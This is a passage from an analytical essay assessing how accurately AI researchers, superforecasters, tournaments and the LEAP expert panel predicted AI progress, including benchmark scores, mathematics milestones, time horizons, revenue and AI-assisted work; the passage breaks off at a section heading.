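In 2023, Grace's team asked 1,714 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047. The team asked another 774 researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

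Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ so much. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They may also have pictured more physical work, or employers actually replacing people, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

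Forecasts also depend on whether the survey fixes the years or the probabilities. For the task question, forecasts reached 50% after 17 years when people named a year for each probability, and after 34 years when they named a probability for each year.

These gaps make it hard to say how large an error is. If machines become able to do everything in 2035, 12 years after the survey, the pooled task forecast will have overestimated the wait by a factor of 2, and the occupation forecast by a factor of almost 8. Respondents who got the fixed-probabilities version of the task question will have been off by a factor of only 1.4. All the respondents were AI researchers answering in the same month, so most of that variation comes from the wording.

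Adamczewski combines the two questions and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He prefers to report a range because a single year hides the disagreement. He also found that people have quoted the task result far more often than the occupation result, so readers who know only the 2047 date have seen only the earlier of the survey's two forecasts.

A comparison between rounds is more informative, because the wording stays the same and much of its effect should cancel out.

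### The 13-year jump

The table gives the year in which each pooled forecast reached 50%, as Grace and colleagues report them.

| Round | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The task forecast barely moved for six years, even though the first large language models appeared in that time. The 2023 survey, conducted a little over a year after the 2022 one, then put the date 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those two surveys, and the obvious explanation is that they surprised the field.

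Adding four conferences doesn't seem to explain the change, since their respondents held similar opinions to those from the original two. The change was also statistically significant among respondents to the fixed-probabilities version. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected human-level machines in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years given by the combined 2022 sample.

Good forecasters change their minds when something surprising happens, so a big revision doesn't prove bias. A biased group's revisions keep going in the same direction. The occupation forecast moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Of the 18 task forecasts that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. Researchers were pushing back their dates for many tasks while, on Levermore's scoring, their original dates had been about right overall.

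Forecasts for the near-term tasks also moved much less than the headline forecast. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for the 32 repeated tasks came forward by one year, with 21 earlier and 11 later. Researchers may have learned more from ChatGPT about general ability than about any single task. But if they had based their long-range forecast on expectations about particular abilities, a one-year change in those expectations would probably not have changed the forecast by 13 years. The long-range forecast probably reflects a general impression of how fast the field is moving, and such impressions can change quickly.

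The survey also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Grace's team projected the rest at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, shorter than the median of 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about every task. The projection assumed no acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the first half.

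### Famous open problems in mathematics

Mathematics produced the survey's largest known miss. In 2016, the median researcher in Levermore's table expected AI to take 35 years to win the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, and 50 years to both think up and prove theorems fit for the top journals. By 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the pooled forecast was 22 years for proving publishable theorems and 27 years, or 2050, for solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Solving an open problem had the most distant forecast of all 39 tasks, three years later than the date for machines outperforming humans at every task.

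Todd reports that the median had moved to about 2054 in the December 2024 round. The four-year difference may come from summarising the answers differently, but the forecast date had clearly not become earlier.

Other forecasters expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem earlier, but still not in the near future. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw it. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI forecasts, called it "pure fantasy".

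In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize Problems.

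In December 2024, the median researcher expected to wait about 29 years, but the first solution took 21 months. If the chance were the same every year, a 29-year median would imply about a 4% chance of a solution in the first 21 months. Since the solution did arrive, the Brier penalty is 0.92 for a 4% forecast and 0.86 for Todd's 7%, both close to the maximum of 1. The LEAP experts did better, with penalties of 0.04 for those who said 81% and 0.49 for those who said 30%, but they had the advantage of a deadline 14 years later.

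### An underestimated trend or a new kind of ability?

If this was a magnitude error, there must have been an existing trend that forecasters underestimated. The best candidate is FrontierMath, where scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Continuing that rise in log-odds for another nine months gives about 90%, close to the actual score of 94% in September 2026. But the result depends heavily on the starting value. Starting from the roughly 25% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024, the same method gives only about 54%. A forecaster could therefore have defended either the steep path or a much flatter one.

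FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so a high score doesn't show that an AI can settle a famous conjecture. Todd says he suspected that original insight might lag well behind such scores. AI had solved no famous problems before 2026, so forecasters had no trend in such solutions to extend.

However, a count of zero can be misleading when ability is growing steadily. If AI starts with a one-in-a-million chance of solving each problem in some class, and the log-odds rise by 3.5 a year (about the rate on FrontierMath in 2025 when measured from 2%), the chance is still only about one in 900 after two years. It reaches about 4% after three years and slightly better than even after four. Someone counting solved problems would see almost none for three years and then many in the fourth, even though the log-odds rose at the same rate throughout.

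The events of 2026 look more like continuous progress than an isolated breakthrough. Hundreds of solutions arrived within weeks of the first famous one, and FrontierMath scores passed 90% the same year. The researchers' forecasts suggest that they also expected continuous progress in mathematics, since they predicted that AI would produce publishable theorems five years before it solved a famous open problem. If so, they had a plausible order of events but were badly wrong about the speed.

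The argument for a new kind of ability is that the steady climb is much easier to see in hindsight. The 3.5 in the example comes from a test with known answers, and people disagreed about whether the same rate applied to open problems. It was reasonable to doubt this in 2024. But to put the median 29 years away, respondents had to be fairly confident either that the skill would not carry over or that progress would slow sharply. They gave dates and probabilities but weren't asked which of these they believed, so we can't tell how much each belief contributed to the miss.

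## How forecasting tournaments have fared

Researchers in Grace's surveys forecast dates decades away and received the same payment whatever they answered. Tournaments reward accuracy and settle many questions within a few years, so entrants have a reason to find out what the best systems can already do. Three tournaments that opened between December 2020 and June 2022 now have enough resolved questions to show whether this improved forecasts.

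### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate forecasts. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had released, consists of competition problems for high-school students. MMLU tests expert knowledge. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a short video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how many small pictures a system still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them to mislead it.

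Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four years, or about $20 per person per question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

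Results on MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Only the result on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures resistance to attack more than ability, was below the forecast. Steinhardt found it worrying that capabilities had improved faster than expected while robustness had improved more slowly, though a single robustness benchmark is weak evidence of a pattern.

The best MATH score at the time of the forecasts was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise by 0.67 in log-odds, but it rose by 2.61, a pace ratio of 3.9. For MMLU, the pace ratio is 4.4 if the starting point is GPT-3's score after extra training (53.9%) and 1.8 if it is GPT-3's score without that training (43.9%).

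The MATH result also depended heavily on timing. Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the question resolved, and it raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had waited until 1 July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Still, the forecasters gave almost no weight to a jump of that size, even though few teams had yet tried to solve the benchmark. The deadline does not explain the MMLU miss, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had set that record three months earlier.

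Low pay may have produced careless forecasts, and Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without such limits. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, who had entered the Hypermind contest, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the software's limits.

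Steinhardt would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised that they expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

### What changed in the second year

After that result, Steinhardt published his own forecasts. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a one-hour exercise with his research group. They calculated that MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, a pace that would take them to 85.1% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so they guessed that MATH would improve at 60% of its earlier speed and reach 71%. Adding up the likely gains from particular improvements, such as better ways of choosing among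 several attempted answers, also gave 71%. Steinhardt then saw that Metaculus forecasters expected 74% and raised his median to 73%.

For MMLU, the group estimated past progress at 1.2 points a month and assumed it would continue at three-quarters of that speed. Steinhardt's median was 82%, close to the Metaculus forecast. Hypermind's forecasters expected only 72.5%, which Steinhardt thought was too low even before the outcome was known. Combining the strengths of two existing models would have reached 74.2%.

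By June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of GPT-4.

| Forecaster | MATH forecast | Pace ratio | MMLU forecast | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 1.4 | 72.5% | 4.7 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 0.8 | 82% | 1.4 |
| Metaculus | 74% | 0.8 | about 82% | about 1.4 |

In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his own MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast. He judged that Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's MATH forecast was also reasonable, but the MMLU outcome was again far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters had considered likely.

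One round of feedback didn't reliably make Hypermind's forecasts more accurate. Between the first year and the second, its error on MATH shrank from 37.6 points to 5.5, but its error on MMLU grew from 10.4 points to 13.9, which is a doubling in log-odds.

Hypermind's second MATH forecast was more accurate mainly because progress slowed, from 2.6 in log-odds over the first year to 0.8 over the second. It doesn't show that the forecasters had learned to expect faster progress. In 2021, they predicted that the score would rise from 12.7% to 21% between June 2022 and June 2023, which is 0.60 in log-odds. A year later, they knew that the score was 50.3% and predicted 64.1%, a rise of 0.57. They had corrected the starting point but expected almost the same pace. This is only suggestive, because the people answering may have changed between the two years, and a reader of Steinhardt's results asked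 whether some old forecasts had never been updated.

Metaculus forecasters learned from the text of their MATH and MMLU questions that the 2022 outcomes had fallen outside the earlier forecasters' intervals. Their own forecasts were slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU, which is roughly consistent with unbiased forecasting. Steinhardt also listed his past underestimates as a reason to forecast higher. But neither he nor the Metaculus forecasters had made scored forecasts in the first year, so nobody can compare their errors before and after the feedback.

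The second year's result also depends on Steinhardt's eligibility rules, which he applied himself while competing. The researchers who set the MATH record had another method that added about ten points, but Steinhardt excluded it because his rules didn't allow its training data. Including it would have raised the outcome to about 80%, and every forecast in the table would have been too low.

Steinhardt also checked whether his reasons had been right. He had correctly expected larger models and better step-by-step reasoning to raise the MATH score, but he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, which he thought added about two points. He had also forgotten that a new record-holder can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had received less training specifically on mathematics than Minerva.

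### Researchers against skilled forecasters

After the first year, Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind, but he based this only on informal conversations. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave him written forecasts from 2022, in which AI specialists and superforecasters predicted the scores that AI would reach in 2024.

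Because the 2024 scores didn't exist yet, he used the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 as a stand-in. That forecast gave the MATH score a 15% chance of exceeding the AI specialists' 95th percentile and a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters'. For MMLU, the chances were 30% and 50%. If the 2022 forecasts had matched the Metaculus forecast, all four figures would have been about 5%. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the specialists, the superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

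That reversed his opinion of researchers. He suggested that people try harder when they have to write down a number and may win money for it, and that researchers who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right than those who don't. If so, we can't learn much from the specialists' good result about the thousands of researchers who answer a survey once.

Some participants also knew more than others. One person who entered both contests commented that they skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. They also suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had led less informed forecasters to give lower answers.

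### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

Steinhardt's contest covered four benchmarks, and he paid particular attention to two of them. A much broader tournament had opened on Metaculus eight months earlier, with questions about test scores, computing power, research papers and the economy. Open Philanthropy commissioned it and recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to collaborate on it.

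Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes a tournament with a $50,000 prize pool, of which $6,500 was for essays. The rest went to the top five forecasters in each of three rounds and in the overall ranking. Paying only the top five gave entrants some reason to make bold forecasts, since a cautious answer that left them in tenth place earned nothing. Entrants also had to answer long-range questions that would resolve after the organisers had paid the prizes. Metaculus told them these answers would not affect their ranking, so the incentive to be accurate was weakest for the longest-range forecasts.

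*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. It found no bias overall but errors in opposite directions on different kinds of question. The table counts the outcomes in his data by where they fell relative to the forecast quartiles, with faster progress always counted as higher.

| Kind of question | Above the upper quartile | Between the quartiles | Below the lower quartile |
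|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (32) | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Research papers (17) | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Computing power (10) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Economic measures (10) | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| All (69) | 15 | 31 | 23 |

Unbiased, well-calibrated forecasts would put about 17 of the 69 outcomes in each outer column and 35 in the middle. The totals are not far from that, but all 15 outcomes above the upper quartile were benchmark scores. The pooled result looks unbiased because forecasts that were too low for benchmark scores offset forecasts that were too high for nearly everything else. For economic measures, the tendency to forecast too high was too weak to distinguish from chance.

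The benchmark errors were also small in absolute terms. Forecasters expected a score of 86.9% on the image test ImageNet in January 2022, and the outcome was 88.3%. Most questions were about established tests whose scores were rising slowly, and the usual mistake was to be too confident that the current record would stand. On Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, forecasters put half their probability between 83.3% and 83.4% for June 2021, and the outcome was 84.3%. The underestimate was modest compared with the MATH miss, but the interval was much too narrow.

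The 32 benchmark results are also not independent, because the questions covered only 13 tests and indexes, most of them at two or three dates. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress. He didn't assume this would continue, because he expected forecasters to have learned from the experience.

Some of the overestimates came from assuming that a growth trend would continue. Forecasters expected about 9,600 new papers on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, apparently because they extrapolated past exponential growth, but the actual number was about 8,100. Over short periods, the number of papers can also depend on when conferences set their deadlines, so it is a poor measure of how quickly the field is growing.

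The errors on computing power are weaker evidence about AI than the category's name suggests. Six of the ten questions concerned a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations rather than train AI. Two more asked how much graphics performance a dollar would buy, and forecasters missed badly because prices jumped after the pandemic. In one case, they expected almost three times the performance per dollar that buyers got.

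The remaining two questions asked about the largest amount of computing power used to train an AI system, and both outcomes were below the median forecast. For February 2023, forecasters expected about 57,000 petaFLOPS-days (one petaFLOPS-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), but the recorded figure was about 32,000. The deadline fell a month before GPT-4's release, so this figure doesn't include the next large increase.

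### Did the Metaculus forecasts beat guessing?

Prieto scored each forecast with a logarithmic rule:

*S* = log₂(*f*(*x*) / *u*(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability density that forecasters gave to the actual outcome, and *u*(*x*) is the density from spreading probability evenly over the allowed range (on a logarithmic scale for some quantities). A score of 0 is no better than the even spread, and each additional point doubles the density on the actual outcome. The tournament average was 0.70, which corresponds to a typical density about 1.6 times that of the even spread. The average for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times.

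Prieto concluded that the forecasts had narrowly beaten chance. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, replied that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for the site. On most other questions, forecasters could make their final predictions much nearer the time of the outcome, which made the task easier. But within the tournament, Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the gap between closing and resolution grew.

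A broader review by Metaculus of 152 resolved AI questions was more favourable. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the site's weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.182, clearly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Forecasts can beat guessing overall and still be biased on one kind of question. An earlier review, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much AI progress. Researchers found strong evidence of underestimation only when they looked at test scores separately, especially those of language models.

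### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) required much more work from each participant. Its 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own type, and then joined mixed groups before revising their answers. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

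Participants made their initial forecasts around July 2022, just after Google published the Minerva result. Superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, barely above Minerva's existing score. Steinhardt concluded that they had not taken the result into account, perhaps because some had run out of time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the later round, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

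They still didn't raise them enough. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these probabilities for the outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
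| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The probabilities for the three test scores are presumably the chances of scoring at least that high. If so, the experts' forecasts were low but not badly wrong, since outcomes they considered about 20% to 45% likely should happen fairly often. The superforecasters' low probabilities were a serious miss, even though the same improvement in language models led to all three results.

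Both groups did badly on the question about the Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3% chance, for a Brier penalty of 0.95, and the experts gave it 8.6%, for a penalty of 0.84.

Experts were further off than superforecasters on two climate questions because they expected more progress, so these results don't support the conclusion that experts understood technology better. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts' optimism may also have brought them closer on AI, where progress was fast.

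Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

FRI had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. Forecasters who scored well did not differ noticeably from those who scored badly in how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

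### What medians and simple rules achieved

Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. To see why, suppose each person's error is the sum of a bias *b* that everyone shares and an individual error with variance σ². If the individual errors are independent and average zero, one person's expected squared error is *b*² + σ², and that of the mean of *n* people is *b*² + σ²/*n*. The median behaves similarly when the individual errors are symmetrical. Adding people therefore reduces the individual part of the error but doesn't change the shared bias.

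Pooling forecasts helps most when people err in different directions. On the AI questions, most superforecasters seem to have erred in the same direction, so a larger group would probably have given forecasts that were just as low. This fits with Prieto's finding that accuracy in the Metaculus tournament didn't improve with the number of people answering a question, although every question had at least 25 forecasters.

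FRI also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change from the current value and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The trend rule's success doesn't show that it would correct the underestimation of AI, because the comparison covers all 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. FRI says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. A rule could do well on such questions and still do worse than people on AI. Suppose people have an average error of 1 on every question, while a rule has an error of 0.5 on 34 non-AI questions and 2 on four AI questions. The rule's average error is (34 × 0.5 + 4 × 2)/38, or about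 0.66, which is well below people's average even though its error on AI is twice theirs.

Like the trend rule, the no-change rule matched or beat individual forecasters across the 38 questions, yet anyone who had used it for MATH or MMLU would have missed all the progress that took place. The trend rule's overall success therefore doesn't show that it works for AI. Judging that would require its score on the AI questions alone, which FRI's summary doesn't give.

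Applying the rule to MATH in 2022 would also have required a choice. The record had stayed at about 7% for more than a year before Minerva, so extending the trend on 29 June would have given a forecast of about 7% for 2024. Two days later, extending the rate of 2.9 points a month calculated by Steinhardt's group would have given a score of 100% by about the end of 2023. For the Olympiad, an analyst who looked only at past gold medals would have forecast none, because there had been none, while one who looked at scores on easier mathematics tests might have expected a medal fairly soon. Somebody has to decide which series to extend and how far back to start, and those decisions can matter more than whether a rule or a person makes the forecast.

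## How the LEAP expert panel has fared since 2025

All three tournaments opened before ChatGPT's release. More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. Some of these forecasts have reached their deadlines, and AI progress has exceeded others before their deadlines.

### Who answers the questions

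The organisers wanted experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, so they invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, people who had helped build leading AI models, and researchers at policy institutes. According to Murphy and colleagues, 20 of the 339 experts in the first three waves worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 12 had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

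The expert panel has two comparison groups. The 60 superforecasters were recruited through Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts. Most of the roughly 1,400 members of the public had taken an active part in the institute's earlier studies, and the organisers weight the public's answers to match the American population.

Each wave has five or six questions. The organisers usually show the latest known value of the quantity being forecast, and panelists give forecasts with written reasons. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year, and a superforecaster earns $1,000. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

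In the first wave, experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. The organisers reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results barely changed. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, to the 277 listed in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and by a further 4% in the third.

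### Passed deadlines and forecasts overtaken early

The end of 2026 is still a few weeks away, but some forecasts for it are already wrong. The highest score any model has reached can only rise, so a forecast below the current record is too low. Revenue and survey percentages can fall, so forecasts of them that look too low now may still turn out to be right.

| Question | Median forecast | Latest result | Status |
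|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% | Deadline passed |
| Work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Experts 4% | 5.7% | Deadline passed |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% (September 2026) | Already too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | Already too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours (May 2026) | Public too low, others not settled by this result |
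| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $105bn (August 2026) | Running ahead |
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2027 | Experts 8% | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | Open |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | Rough parity (July 2026) | Running ahead |

An early count like this one overstates how often the panel's forecasts were too low. A forecast that is too low is proven wrong as soon as the record passes it, but one that is too high cannot be proven wrong until its deadline. Even a panel that erred equally often in both directions would seem to underestimate progress at first.

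Resolution criteria can also keep a question open after AI has done what the question describes. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave a 2% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution is published before accepting it.

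### FrontierMath

In summer 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the first three of FrontierMath's four tiers. The organisers told them the record was 19%. The median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar answers, and the public's medians were 27%, 38% and 50%.

The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, which gives a pace ratio of about 1.7 for the experts and 2.4 for the public. The typical expert's 75th percentile was 41%, so the outcome was near the top of the range experts thought likely. The public's 75th percentile was 35%, well below the outcome. Much of the rise came soon after panelists answered, when Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% in August.

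The AI Digest respondents had answered about six months earlier, and Epoch AI found that their median of 40% was almost exactly right. The two groups had seen different starting values, which may explain some of the gap. Many AI Digest respondents knew that OpenAI had reported about 25% for o3, while LEAP's starting value of 19% came from Epoch AI's own test of a later model, o4-mini.

The forecasts for later years were much further off. The typical expert gave only a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI's repairs to faulty problems in June 2026 may account for some of the rise, but they can't explain how models went from scoring 19% in spring 2025 to solving nearly all of the test.

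Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, says he forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Murphy and colleagues list the question's dates as the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so his first figure may have been for the start of 2026. That would fit his remark that he was more optimistic than most panelists, and his error would be about nine points instead of more than 60.

### Fifteen programming problems

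*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of competitive programming problems, drawing on the knowledge of international contest medalists. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP panelists forecast the best score on its hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

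Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%). Solving eight would give 53%. Todd's figure probably comes from a different set or a different model, because the benchmark's maintainers keep adding new contest problems and the institute's figure is for the set from the third quarter of 2025.

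The standard error of a 33% score on 15 problems is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 15), or about 12 percentage points, so a difference of three problems between the two scores could easily be due to chance.

Because the set is small, the experts' miss amounts to only a few problems. When they answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and a score of 14% would mean solving about two. The commenter pointed out that those four models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that any AI had solved. That count makes the improvement look smaller, but the question was about the best single model's score. The Forecasting Research Institute expects it to resolve at 33% or more, which would make both the median expert's forecast of 14% and Todd's own forecast of 23% too low.

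Not everyone on the panel expected slow progress. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

### Time horizons

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

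The experts had not expected the trend to slow down in the short term. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about 8.4 months implies a doubling time of

8.4 × ln 2 / ln(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7 months

This is close to the long-run rate for tasks that AI completes half the time. But almost nine-tenths of the rise panelists expected by December, on a logarithmic scale, had happened before the survey closed. Todd dates the three-hour result to April, so the 1.5-hour starting value may have been nearly out of date when panelists saw it. He had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought it was on track. If he is right, the other medians will also be much too low.

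The panelists' longer-range answers imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the time horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Reaching it only in 2030 would mean a doubling time of 29 to 39 months. The median expert may be a different person on each question, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

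### Revenue and AI-assisted work

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd reports that they had already reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies may be too high. Revenue would have to more than double between August and December to reach it, unless his total includes a lot of revenue from other companies. He counts three of his LEAP forecasts, including this one, as within his intervals so far, and two as much too low.

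The experts' low forecast of AI use at work may partly reflect the baseline they were given. In the third wave, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 4% of American work hours by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The organisers had told panelists that the share in 2024 was 2%, but the researchers who ran the survey behind that figure later revised it to 4.1%. An update to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) attributes the revision to a change in the order of the survey questions.

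Experts therefore expected the share to double, but it rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. The pace ratio in log-odds is about 0.5 with the corrected starting value, so adoption grew more slowly than they expected. With the old starting value, the ratio would be 1.5, and the same forecast would look like an underestimate.

The experts' forecast of 8% for 2027 looks reasonable. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share reached 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% about a year and a half earlier. Another 2.2-point rise would bring it to 8.5% by the end of 2027, while the same percentage growth would bring it to 9.7%. Growth would have to be faster than in either case to reach Todd's forecast of 12%.

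Forecasts for self-driving taxis will test whether experts expect too much when a technology has to spread through the physical world. Self-driving taxis carried about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% by the end of 2027. The median expert forecast 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland thought the experts gave too little weight to regulation and the difficulty of expanding from city to city.

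### Second answers about 2040

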